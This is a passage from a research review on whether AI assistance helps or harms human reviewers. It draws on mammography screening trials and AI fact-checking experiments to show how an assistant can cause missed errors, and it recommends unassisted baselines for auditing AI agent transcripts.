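*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière) pooled 13 studies with about a million screens. Programmes with AI found about as many cancers as those without it (1% more, with a 95% interval from 4% fewer to 7% more). Using AI for triage reduced recalls by 11%. When the AI replaced the second reader, the effect on recalls varied widely between studies. AI marks on the image seemed to raise detection by 31%, but only two studies tested them and the interval includes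 zero. Most of the 13 studies applied an AI to old mammograms, so they could not show how readers behave when they see its output.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI arm, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

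*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that in the trial's early results, the AI arm found 29% more cancers at screening, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

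| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. An ordinary test for a difference would not have been enough, because a trial that is too small will usually find no significant difference even when the new method is worse. The researchers would accept AI-supported reading only if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%, the trial's margin.

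The interval cancer rate in the AI arm was 0.88 times the rate in the other arm, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit was below the 1.20 cutoff, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the interval includes 1. Each arm had about 53,000 women, so an 18% rise, which remains possible, would mean about 17 more interval cancers in the AI arm.

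The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. The calculation counts every interval cancer as a miss. If the AI arm had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but had as many interval cancers as the other arm, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. A programme can therefore raise this figure by finding slow-growing cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. The position paper notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit.

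The types of interval cancer are also reassuring. The AI arm had fewer invasive ones (75, compared with 89 in the other arm) and fewer that had reached at least the second of four size stages (38, compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, without a formal test.

### Interval cancers as a delayed answer

Interval cancers are a good outcome measure for a trial because they are found without anyone choosing which cleared mammograms to check again. A woman with symptoms sees a doctor whatever the radiologists or the AI decided. The count therefore avoids the verification bias described earlier, and no one has to treat a second reading as the truth.

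Screening programmes use the interval cancer rate as a key quality indicator, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Kristina Lång, senior author of the MASAI paper, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Few trials could follow enough women for long enough to measure deaths directly.

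The main disadvantage is the wait. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results in 2026. By then a programme may be using a newer version of the software.

Random assignment should divide the interval cancers that are not reading errors about equally between the arms, so they don't favour either method, but they do make the comparison less sensitive to reading errors. Suppose a quarter of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, the upper end of the range in the previous section. An 18% rise in all interval cancers could then reflect a rise of about 70% in the visible ones. MASAI's 20% margin is therefore a much looser limit on radiologists' misses than it first appears.

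### Why MASAI does not count assistant-induced misses

The MASAI trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, so it measured the combined effect of at least three differences. In the AI arm, most mammograms had one reader instead of two, readers saw a risk score, and some readers saw marks on the image.

Suppose the AI gives a visible cancer a score of 3 and the only radiologist to read the mammogram clears it. The radiologist may have been less careful because of the low score, which would make this an assistant-induced miss. But the same radiologist might have overlooked the cancer without the AI, and a second reader might have caught it. The AI arm has no unassisted reading of this mammogram that could show which explanation is right.

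Kallus's limits for such cases are wide here. About 82 women in the AI arm had an interval cancer. Since the AI arm had the higher sensitivity, standard double reading might have caught none of these. In principle, it could also have caught all 82, if AI-supported reading caught enough other cancers that double reading would have missed.

A health service deciding whether to adopt this exact procedure needs to know the combined effect. MASAI is of little help to an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers rely too much on an assistant, because the trial's favourable overall result could include some harm from reliance.

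### Studies that hid the AI from the first readers

Some studies hid the AI's output from radiologists until they had given their own verdicts. The largest described here is ScreenTrustCAD, which Hall (2023) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests AI is Equivalent to Radiologists for Double Reading*. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. Any mammogram that at least one of the three found abnormal went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists could see the AI's findings. The researchers could then work out how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found.

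| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---:|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The differences between the rows show that the AI found 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged but missed 23 that at least one of them had flagged. If the AI had replaced one radiologist, screening would have found those 19 cancers but missed 8 that the two radiologists found.

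Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI would have raised the number of abnormal findings by 21%, but recalls would have fallen by 4% because the consensus discussions dismissed so many of those findings. Using both radiologists and AI found the most cancers but required 50% more consensus discussions than using the two radiologists alone.

ScreenTrustCAD could not compare interval cancers between combinations of readers, because every woman had all three readings and one final decision. The count of 269 cancers also excludes any that all three readers missed.

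A smaller German study with a similar design, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), followed 15,356 women. The two radiologists reading each woman's scans could see the AI's results only at the consensus meeting. Of the 115 cancers found, the radiologists detected 105 and the AI 102, so the AI added 10 and missed 13. Adding the AI also increased consensus cases from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838.

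The AI and the radiologists tended to miss different kinds of cancer. Of the 10 cancers that only the AI found, 9 were invasive, and all 9 had a profile associated with slower growth. Four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The numbers are small, but they suggest that counting cancers without regard to type may not be enough. If radiologists became less careful when the AI flagged nothing, they could miss a few dangerous cancers while finding a larger number of milder ones.

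The radiologists in both studies gave their first verdicts without seeing the AI's output, so it could not have caused them to miss cancers in those readings. Such studies reveal which cancers readers might miss if a programme showed them the AI's output, but not how many they would miss.

### What arbitrators did with the AI's findings

Retrospective studies had raised hopes that AI could catch many interval cancers earlier. In the Swedish study *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, an AI system detected 19% of interval cancers on the preceding screening mammogram.

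A Dutch study of 42,236 mammograms, described by Allegretto in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, found similar potential. One reader plus the AI would have recalled women with 282 of the 291 cancers found at screening, 29 of the 102 interval cancers and 38 of the 187 cancers found later. Sensitivity was 8.4% higher than with two human readers, but recalls rose from 1,244 to 2,112.

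These gains depend on somebody acting on the AI's flags, which an arbitrator might dismiss, so the Dutch researchers called for an effective arbitration process. The Norwegian study *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* also warned that most interval cancers had only subtle signs or none, so human readers would probably not recall the women.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with real arbitrators. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres to compare the original two readers with the first reader paired with an AI. Google made the AI, and some of its staff took part in the study. Twenty-two mammogram readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer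 within 39 months.

The next table gives the number of cancers flagged by at least one reader and the number still recalled after arbitration.

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | One person and AI: flagged | One person and AI: recalled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
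| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

The first row favours the human pair by design, since the original screening could find a cancer only if at least one of its readers had flagged it. The other two rows show that the AI's potential advantage shrank after arbitration. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI between them flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers, compared with 51 for two people. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21. Over the whole study, replacing the second reader with the AI met the researchers' standard for non-inferiority but did not lead to clearly earlier detection.

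Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Most of these cancers, 80 of the 93, came to light between screenings or at the next one. Warren and colleagues examined the AI's marks in the 84 cases with a known location:

- In 24 cases, the AI marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20 cases, it marked the cancer and also some harmless areas.
- In 4 cases, it marked only one of several cancers.
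- In 36 cases, its marks were all in the wrong place.

In the last group, the AI was right that the woman had cancer, but an arbitrator who looked only at the marked area would have had good reason to dismiss the flag. A score based only on whether the AI recalled the right women counts these cases as correct. For transcripts, an organisation should likewise check whether an assistant flagged the actual problem or something else in the same transcript.

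Arbitrators also had reasons to distrust the AI. They correctly overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases in which it had flagged a healthy woman. They could see earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, so they may have dismissed some marks because the area had not changed. The AI gave no confidence score or explanation for its marks.

These results are close to the opposite of automation bias, but they cover only how people respond when the AI flags something. If neither the first reader nor the AI flagged a cancer, the case never reached arbitration. The first readers had also made their decisions years earlier, without the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore could not test whether readers become less careful when an AI flags nothing, which is the most likely way for an AI assistant to cause misses.

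Replacing the second reader with AI also moved work to the arbitrators. Human screening reads fell by 46%, counting those for cases the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. If arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read, total reading time falls by about 40%.

A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that replacing a reader with AI also causes some cancers to be missed before arbitration. One reader and the AI detected more cancers in total than two readers did, but missed 40 that the two readers had detected. These losses came from removing a person, not from showing the AI's verdict to the remaining reader.

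In GEMINI, another prospective evaluation, an AI flagged 1,345 cases for additional review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. The reviewers dismissed most of the other cases quickly, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they assessed the AI critically. But speed doesn't show that the dismissals were right. Warren and colleagues found real cancers among dismissed flags, so a programme should follow up such women before concluding that the dismissals were right.

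### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Laboratory experiments can show how readers respond when an AI makes a mistake, because researchers control what it suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known mammography experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

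| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. The results don't show how many errors the suggestions caused, because the figures in the left-hand column include help from correct suggestions. Estimating the harm would require comparison with unaided readings of the same mammograms. A wrong BI-RADS category is also not always a missed cancer. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the experiment gives little indication of how often such errors would occur in a real programme.

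A 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave doctors in training deliberately wrong AI interpretations of breast images and counted automation bias whenever a doctor's answer matched the AI's error. That count can include mistakes the doctor would have made without AI, which accounted for most of the mistakes in the lung pathology trial described earlier.

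*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used a real AI and the mistakes it actually made. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each saw marks from a first reader, randomly either the AI or one of five other radiologists. For a random half of the cases, they also learned whether the first reader was human.

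The second readers' final decisions had a sensitivity of 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a person did. After the researchers accounted for whether the first reader was right, second readers did better with the AI, mainly because they were more willing to reject its false alarms. The lower sensitivity was therefore not caused by following the AI too readily. Telling second readers who had read first raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

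But the second readers' suspicion also led them to dismiss 13 correct findings, all from the AI. There were about 184 AI-first readings of breasts with cancer, so these dismissals lowered sensitivity by about 7 percentage points, more than the gap between the AI-first and human-first results.

Second readers also left many omissions uncorrected. The first reader, AI or human, missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in only 20 of them. The second review was not blind, and the study had no comparison group of second readers who worked without any marks, so some of the cancers missed in the other 32 readings may simply have been hard to see. Cancer was also far more common in the study than in ordinary screening.

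Readers can therefore rely on an AI too much or too little. Dratsch and colleagues gave their readers reasons to trust the suggestions, while Warren's arbitrators saw a long series of false alarms. An organisation should test its reviewers with the assistant they use and record separately how they respond when it flags a case and when it does not.

### How detection can rise while the AI induces misses

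In the transcript example, reviewers using the assistant caught more problems overall but fewer of those it missed. The same can happen in breast screening. The next table starts with three figures from Lehnen and colleagues' study, in which the AI flagged 102 of 115 cancers and missed 13, while an average radiologist found 88. The other figures in the table are invented.

| AI's verdict | Cancers | Found by a radiologist alone | Found by a radiologist who sees the AI's marks |
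|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 102 | 80 | 95 |
| Missed | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 115 | 88 | 99 |

The radiologist finds 11 more cancers with the AI, and sensitivity rises from 77% to 86%. But at least four of the cancers in the second row are assistant-induced misses. In a trial arm with 340 cancers, the same proportions would mean about 44 additional cancers found and about 12 missed because of the AI. The trial's results would show only the net gain of about 32.

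A trial like MASAI could look for these losses by running the AI on the control arm's mammograms without showing anyone the results. Researchers could then compare women with low scores across the two arms. If those in the AI arm had more interval cancers, the low scores might be leading radiologists to miss cancers.

But removing the second reader could cause the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, the trial would need a third arm in which one radiologist reads each low-scoring mammogram without seeing the score. Even a trial of MASAI's size would have few interval cancers in each group, so this comparison would probably need several hundred thousand women.

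### Newer trials

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work published up to 2025, recommends replicating the randomised result in a second health system, because the increase in detection came from a single trial of one AI in one country. The UK has begun a much larger trial, which will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). If the remaining reader cannot see the AI's output, the trial will have an unassisted human verdict on every mammogram.

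Another approach is to give some cleared women a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, which studied women with negative mammograms but high AI risk scores. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. Like an audit of only the most suspicious cleared items, the study cannot show how many cancers remain among women with low AI scores.

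## What comparisons with unassisted reviewers show about evaluating AI output

Evaluators of AI output have no measure as reliable as a count of interval cancers, so researchers test assisted reviewers on items with known answers. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had people check sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. Agarwal and colleagues used statements that people had written from Wikipedia, so their study tests AI-assisted fact-checking rather than the evaluation of AI output. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people judge an AI's answers to specialist questions.

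| Study | Reviewers | Unassisted group | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Online workers, not selected for fact-checking skill | Yes, in each of three waves | Majority vote of three raters trained in fact-checking |
| Agarwal and colleagues | US adults recruited online | Yes | Annotators who checked the statements against Wikipedia |
| Recchia and colleagues | 106 UK-based freelancers, mostly not specialists | No | Experts in each subject |

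About 35% of the statements in Agarwal's experiment were false and 25% of the answers in Recchia's main experiment were wrong, so neither study shows how people behave when only one item in a hundred contains a problem, as in the transcript example.

### How much of the AI's output to show

Jain's AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether the quotations supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

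Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time.

In a second wave, the researchers tested whether assistance would help people with those difficult sentences. They compared ten separate groups of about 70 people. (The paper sometimes refers to ten forms of assistance, but one of the ten groups was unassisted.) Eight groups saw different selections from the AI's output:

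- **Search results:** its queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the quotations it considered most relevant, always shown together with the search results.
- **Reasoning:** its list of claims and its explanation of the evidence for each.
- **Judgments:** its verdict on the sentence and, if the reasoning was also shown, on each claim.
- **Confidence:** a percentage, labelled low, medium or high.

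The ninth assisted group saw a "debate", in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

The next table compares three of the groups. The figure marked "about" isn't in the paper, but it follows from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
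| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments did slightly better overall than unassisted raters, but the difference was not statistically significant. This overall result combines two large effects in opposite directions. On the 169 of 280 sentences where the AI was right, the assistance added about 25 correct answers. On the other 111, where it was wrong, the assistance removed about 18. By Kallus's rule, the assistance led people into an error they would otherwise have avoided in at least 16% of judgments on those 111 sentences, and possibly in as many as 55%. The study measured accuracy, so these errors include both false alarms and misses.

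Jain and colleagues call it over-reliance when assisted raters do significantly worse than unassisted ones on sentences the AI got wrong. They found it for three forms of assistance: the combination in the last row of the table, the same combination with the confidence score added, and the AI's overall judgment with its confidence but no reasoning. The judgment by itself and the reasoning without a judgment also seemed to lower accuracy on these sentences, but not by a statistically significant amount.

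Raters who saw the debate or only the search results did about as well as unassisted raters, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They may have ignored the material. The debate was twice as long as any other form of assistance.

Evidence with search results was the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy. This finding is less certain than the finding that showing judgments did harm. A difference as large as the one for evidence would arise by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison, but the researchers made nine. If no form of assistance had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would show a difference this large about 19% of the time. The paper also gives the unassisted group's accuracy as 67.3% in the text and 69.3% in a caption, so the gain from evidence could be six points or four.

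Neither warnings nor bonuses for accuracy prevented raters from over-relying on the AI. The researchers told raters several times that the AI could be wrong, and labelled its verdicts as predictions that might be incorrect. In a separate test, raters who scored at least 80% earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still did much worse than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

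In the second wave, every form of assistance made people take longer over each sentence, and those given only search results took the longest.

### Sending people only the uncertain items

Evaluators can also accept the AI's verdicts when its confidence is high and have people judge the rest. When Jain and colleagues combined the AI's verdicts on 1,638 sentences with the majority vote of unassisted raters on the other 280, accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. With votes from raters who had seen the evidence and search results, it reached 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so both combined figures may be slightly too high.

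The method is a form of triage in which nobody reads the items the AI is confident about. Jain's figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, and that about 125 of them, more than half, were on the 1,638 sentences it decided alone and so never reached a person. An organisation that uses this method to review transcripts would still need people to check a random sample of the confident items without the AI's help to find such mistakes.

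Agarwal and colleagues compared similar arrangements. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of statements with an estimate of 70% were true. About 2,000 people then judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order, and could search the web throughout. The table shows four arrangements and the AI working alone.

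| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Unassisted people | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise unassisted people | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its estimate | 74.9% |

When people judged every statement, seeing the AI's estimate raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. In the fifth arrangement, people saw one of only three possible estimates and did just as well as with the exact figure. But when people judged only the statements on which the AI was uncertain, seeing its estimate raised their accuracy by just 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

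An organisation designing an audit could therefore hide the assistant's estimate on uncertain items and collect an unassisted verdict on each, with almost no loss of accuracy. It should first confirm this with its own reviewers, because Agarwal's participants saw only a probability, without the quotations that helped Jain's raters.

### Reviewers who trust the AI too little

Agarwal's participants put too much weight on their own opinions and, overall, didn't follow the AI too readily. When the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true was above 69% or below 33%, people who saw the estimate were less accurate than if they had accepted it. In the first stage of the experiment, 16% of the statements they called certainly true were false, and 29% of those they called certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy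 by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

But people also did less checking when they could see the estimate. They reported using an outside source for 63% of judgements, down from 69%, and spent an average of about 45 seconds per statement, down from about 48. Use of outside sources fell most, by about 11 percentage points, when the AI rated a statement very likely to be true, compared with 3 points when its estimate was uncertain.

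The reduced effort did little harm overall, and the most harm on statements that the AI considered very likely to be false. The researchers estimate that on these statements, people's own information, excluding what they learned from the AI, pointed to the right answer about 3 percentage points less often. A reviewer can therefore check less because of an assistant while still giving its verdict too little weight. An organisation that measures only how often reviewers agree with the assistant would not notice the lost effort.

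Reviewers who distrust the AI become a bigger problem as it improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements by itself with web access. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict that people who saw the model's estimate for every statement would classify only 83.0% correctly. They predicted that sending people only the 13.9% of statements on which the model was uncertain would raise accuracy to 86.7%, barely better than the AI alone. They did not test these predictions on people.

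### A benefit that disappeared with practice

The 91.3% in Jain's study overstates what the evidence contributed. The researchers compared evidence-assisted votes with unassisted votes from the first wave, but people who had taken part before could join the evidence-assisted experiment, and these raters had more practice.

In a third wave, the researchers therefore tested unassisted and assisted raters at the same time, drawing both from the same pool of now experienced people. Individual unassisted raters judged 82.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. When the researchers again used the AI's verdicts on sentences where it was confident and the raters' majority votes on the rest, accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence. The advantage from showing evidence had shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.2.

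An old baseline could have made harmful assistance look useful. In the third wave, raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, were right about 70.0% of the 280 difficult sentences. Unassisted raters in the same wave were right about 74.1%, so the assistance lowered accuracy by about four points. Comparing the assisted raters with the second wave's unassisted group, at 67.3%, would have shown an apparent gain of almost three points.

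The improvement probably came from practice, but some raters had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams, and the mix of people may have changed between waves. Whatever the cause, a fair comparison required an unassisted group from the same period as the assisted group.

Agarwal's results also changed between stages, though not in the same direction. People who saw the AI's estimate for every statement were right 73.5% of the time in July 2024 and 72.3% in September, even though the AI and the type of statement were the same. This 1.2-point drop is about a third of the benefit from assistance. The second stage used different people, who each judged more statements and worked faster, so the researchers could not be sure what caused the drop.

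### Experiments without an unassisted group

Recchia's main experiment shows how much is lost without an unassisted comparison. The freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants went through four steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct.
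2. They read the answer of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which the researchers described as right most of the time.
3. They revised their estimate.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI, then gave a final estimate.

About half of the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so the participants would have done no worse by accepting every answer. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of those suggestions likely to lead a non-expert to the correct answer.

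Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and even more confident after doing their own research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

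That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. Someone who researched a difficult legal question without seeing GPT-4's answer might also have become more confident in the wrong option, because the available web pages were misleading or hard to understand. The participants' first estimates don't rule this out, since they gave them before doing any research. The experiment needed a third group that did the same 20 minutes of research without seeing GPT-4's answer. Beck and colleagues' experiment also lacked an unassisted group.

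### Beating both people and the AI without finding its mistakes

Even if AI-assisted reviewers outperform both unassisted people and the AI alone, that doesn't prove they can detect the AI's errors. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered wrongly, and those who sent no messages did best. This suggests that many people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

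An invented case shows how well that strategy can work. Suppose a person takes a test of 100 questions with four options each, knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest. Unassisted, the person gets about 55 right (40 plus a quarter of 60). The model gets 70 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model on the other 60, the team gets 40 + 42 = 82 right. That is more than either gets alone, but the person has found none of the model's 18 mistakes on the questions they couldn't judge.

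The strategy gives no protection on questions that are too hard for the person, which is where an organisation most needs the check. But the reanalysis doesn't prove that people used the strategy, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers even if participants examined the model's claims carefully. On questions about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, the length of the conversation made no difference.

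In a preliminary experiment with 192 online workers and GPT-3.5, an older model, Recchia and colleagues found no such advantage. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it. A group that also saw arguments for both answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the AI alone.

Comparing the assisted team with the AI alone is therefore as important as comparing it with unassisted people. OpenAI's 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of AI output, is an early example. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but teams of a person and CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when people were more accurate than the AI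 and to lose when the AI was more accurate.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways for people to supervise AI systems, such as longer debates between two models. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which such a method had beaten showing the judges a leading model's own answer.

### Reference labels made by people

People also supplied the answers treated as correct in these experiments, so those answers could contain human errors. In Jain's study, three trained raters labelled each sentence, and the majority label was used. The researchers checked some of the labels and found them very accurate. But if two of the three raters missed the same mistake, the sentence counted as accurate, and an AI that noticed the mistake was marked wrong.

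A few such labels could change the comparison on difficult sentences. Majority votes beat the AI by about 11 percentage points on the 280 sentences, or about 30 sentences. If the trained raters made errors that the online workers repeated and the AI avoided, correcting each of those labels would add one sentence to the AI's score and subtract one from the workers'. Correcting 15 labels, about 5% of the 280, would then erase the workers' lead. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but shared human errors would bias the comparison in the workers' favor.

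Label errors matter more as the AI gets better. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 20 randomly chosen statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the reference label, and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all such disagreements, the model's error rate would fall from 13.6% to about 5.4%. With only 20 statements, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

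Correcting labels only where the AI disagrees with them would overstate the AI's accuracy, because labels that share its mistakes would remain. An organisation should also recheck a random sample of the items on which the label and the AI agree. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen statements in this way. They disagreed with three of the labels and thought three more statements lacked enough information to decide.

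### Checking a grader and checking an assisted reviewer

Evaluators of AI agents already check their automated graders against people, as CAISI, AISI, and Seah and colleagues did in the work described earlier. These checks measure how well the grader works, but not how well a person works while seeing the grader's output.

In Jain's second wave, the AI's accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences was 60.5% with every display, but the accuracy of people who used it ranged from 64.9% with the debate to 73.3% with the evidence. Nobody could have predicted these figures from the AI's accuracy alone, so an organisation has to test its reviewers with the display they use, and test them again when the display changes.

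Labels from assisted reviewers can also inflate estimates of the assistant's sensitivity. In the transcript example, the assistant flags 150 of the 200 problems, so its true sensitivity is 75%. Assisted reviewers catch 160 problems, 145 of which the assistant had flagged. If the organisation treats these reviewers' confirmed findings as the full set of problems, the assistant appears to catch 145/160, or about 91%. Unassisted reviewers catch 140 problems, 110 of which the assistant had flagged, so scoring the assistant against their findings gives about 79%. This estimate is still too high, because unassisted reviewers miss problems too, but it is much closer to the true 75%.

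One random sample can serve both purposes if people review it unassisted and the organisation then settles the correct verdicts separately. It can score the assistant, the assisted reviewers and the unassisted reviewers against the same answers. A published evaluation should give the results separately for each, with the following details:

- the number of items in the sample and how many contained a real problem;
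- whether the evaluator chose the items at random, and from which set;
- what the reviewers could see before they gave their verdicts;
- how the evaluator established the correct answers;
- the share of problems missed and the share of harmless items flagged, with confidence intervals;
- the dates of the assisted and unassisted reviews, and the version of the assistant.

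## Keeping the baseline valid, and acting on the results

An organisation that measures the gap between assisted and unassisted review this year can't assume the gap will be the same next year. The assistant's developer may release a new version, reviewers may gain or lose skill, and the AI agents under test may start causing different problems. Statisticians call such gradual change *drift*. The next table shows how each change could double the net gain in the invented example. It counts the problems that reviewers catch out of every 200.

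| What changed | Caught unaided | Caught with assistance | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (the original example) | 140 | 160 | 20 |
| A new version of the assistant finds more problems | 140 | 180 | 40 |
| Reviewers lose some of their unaided skill | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| More of the problems are of kinds the assistant detects | 145 | 185 | 40 |

If reviewers have lost skill, the organisation catches no more problems than before and is worse off whenever the assistant fails. Reporting only the net gain would make this look like progress, so the organisation should track assisted and unassisted sensitivity separately. Practice can also raise the baseline, as it did in Jain's fact-checking experiments.

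### Finding out what changed

Testing on a fixed set of archived items rules out changes in the items as a cause of changing results. The organisation could choose 200 old transcripts with known problems, add a larger number of harmless ones and settle the correct verdict for each. It would then run each new version of the assistant on this archive and count how many of the 200 problem transcripts it flags. Reviewers would also judge archived transcripts, a few at a time, mixed into their other unassisted work. If they do as well as before on the archive but worse on new transcripts, the new transcripts have probably become harder.

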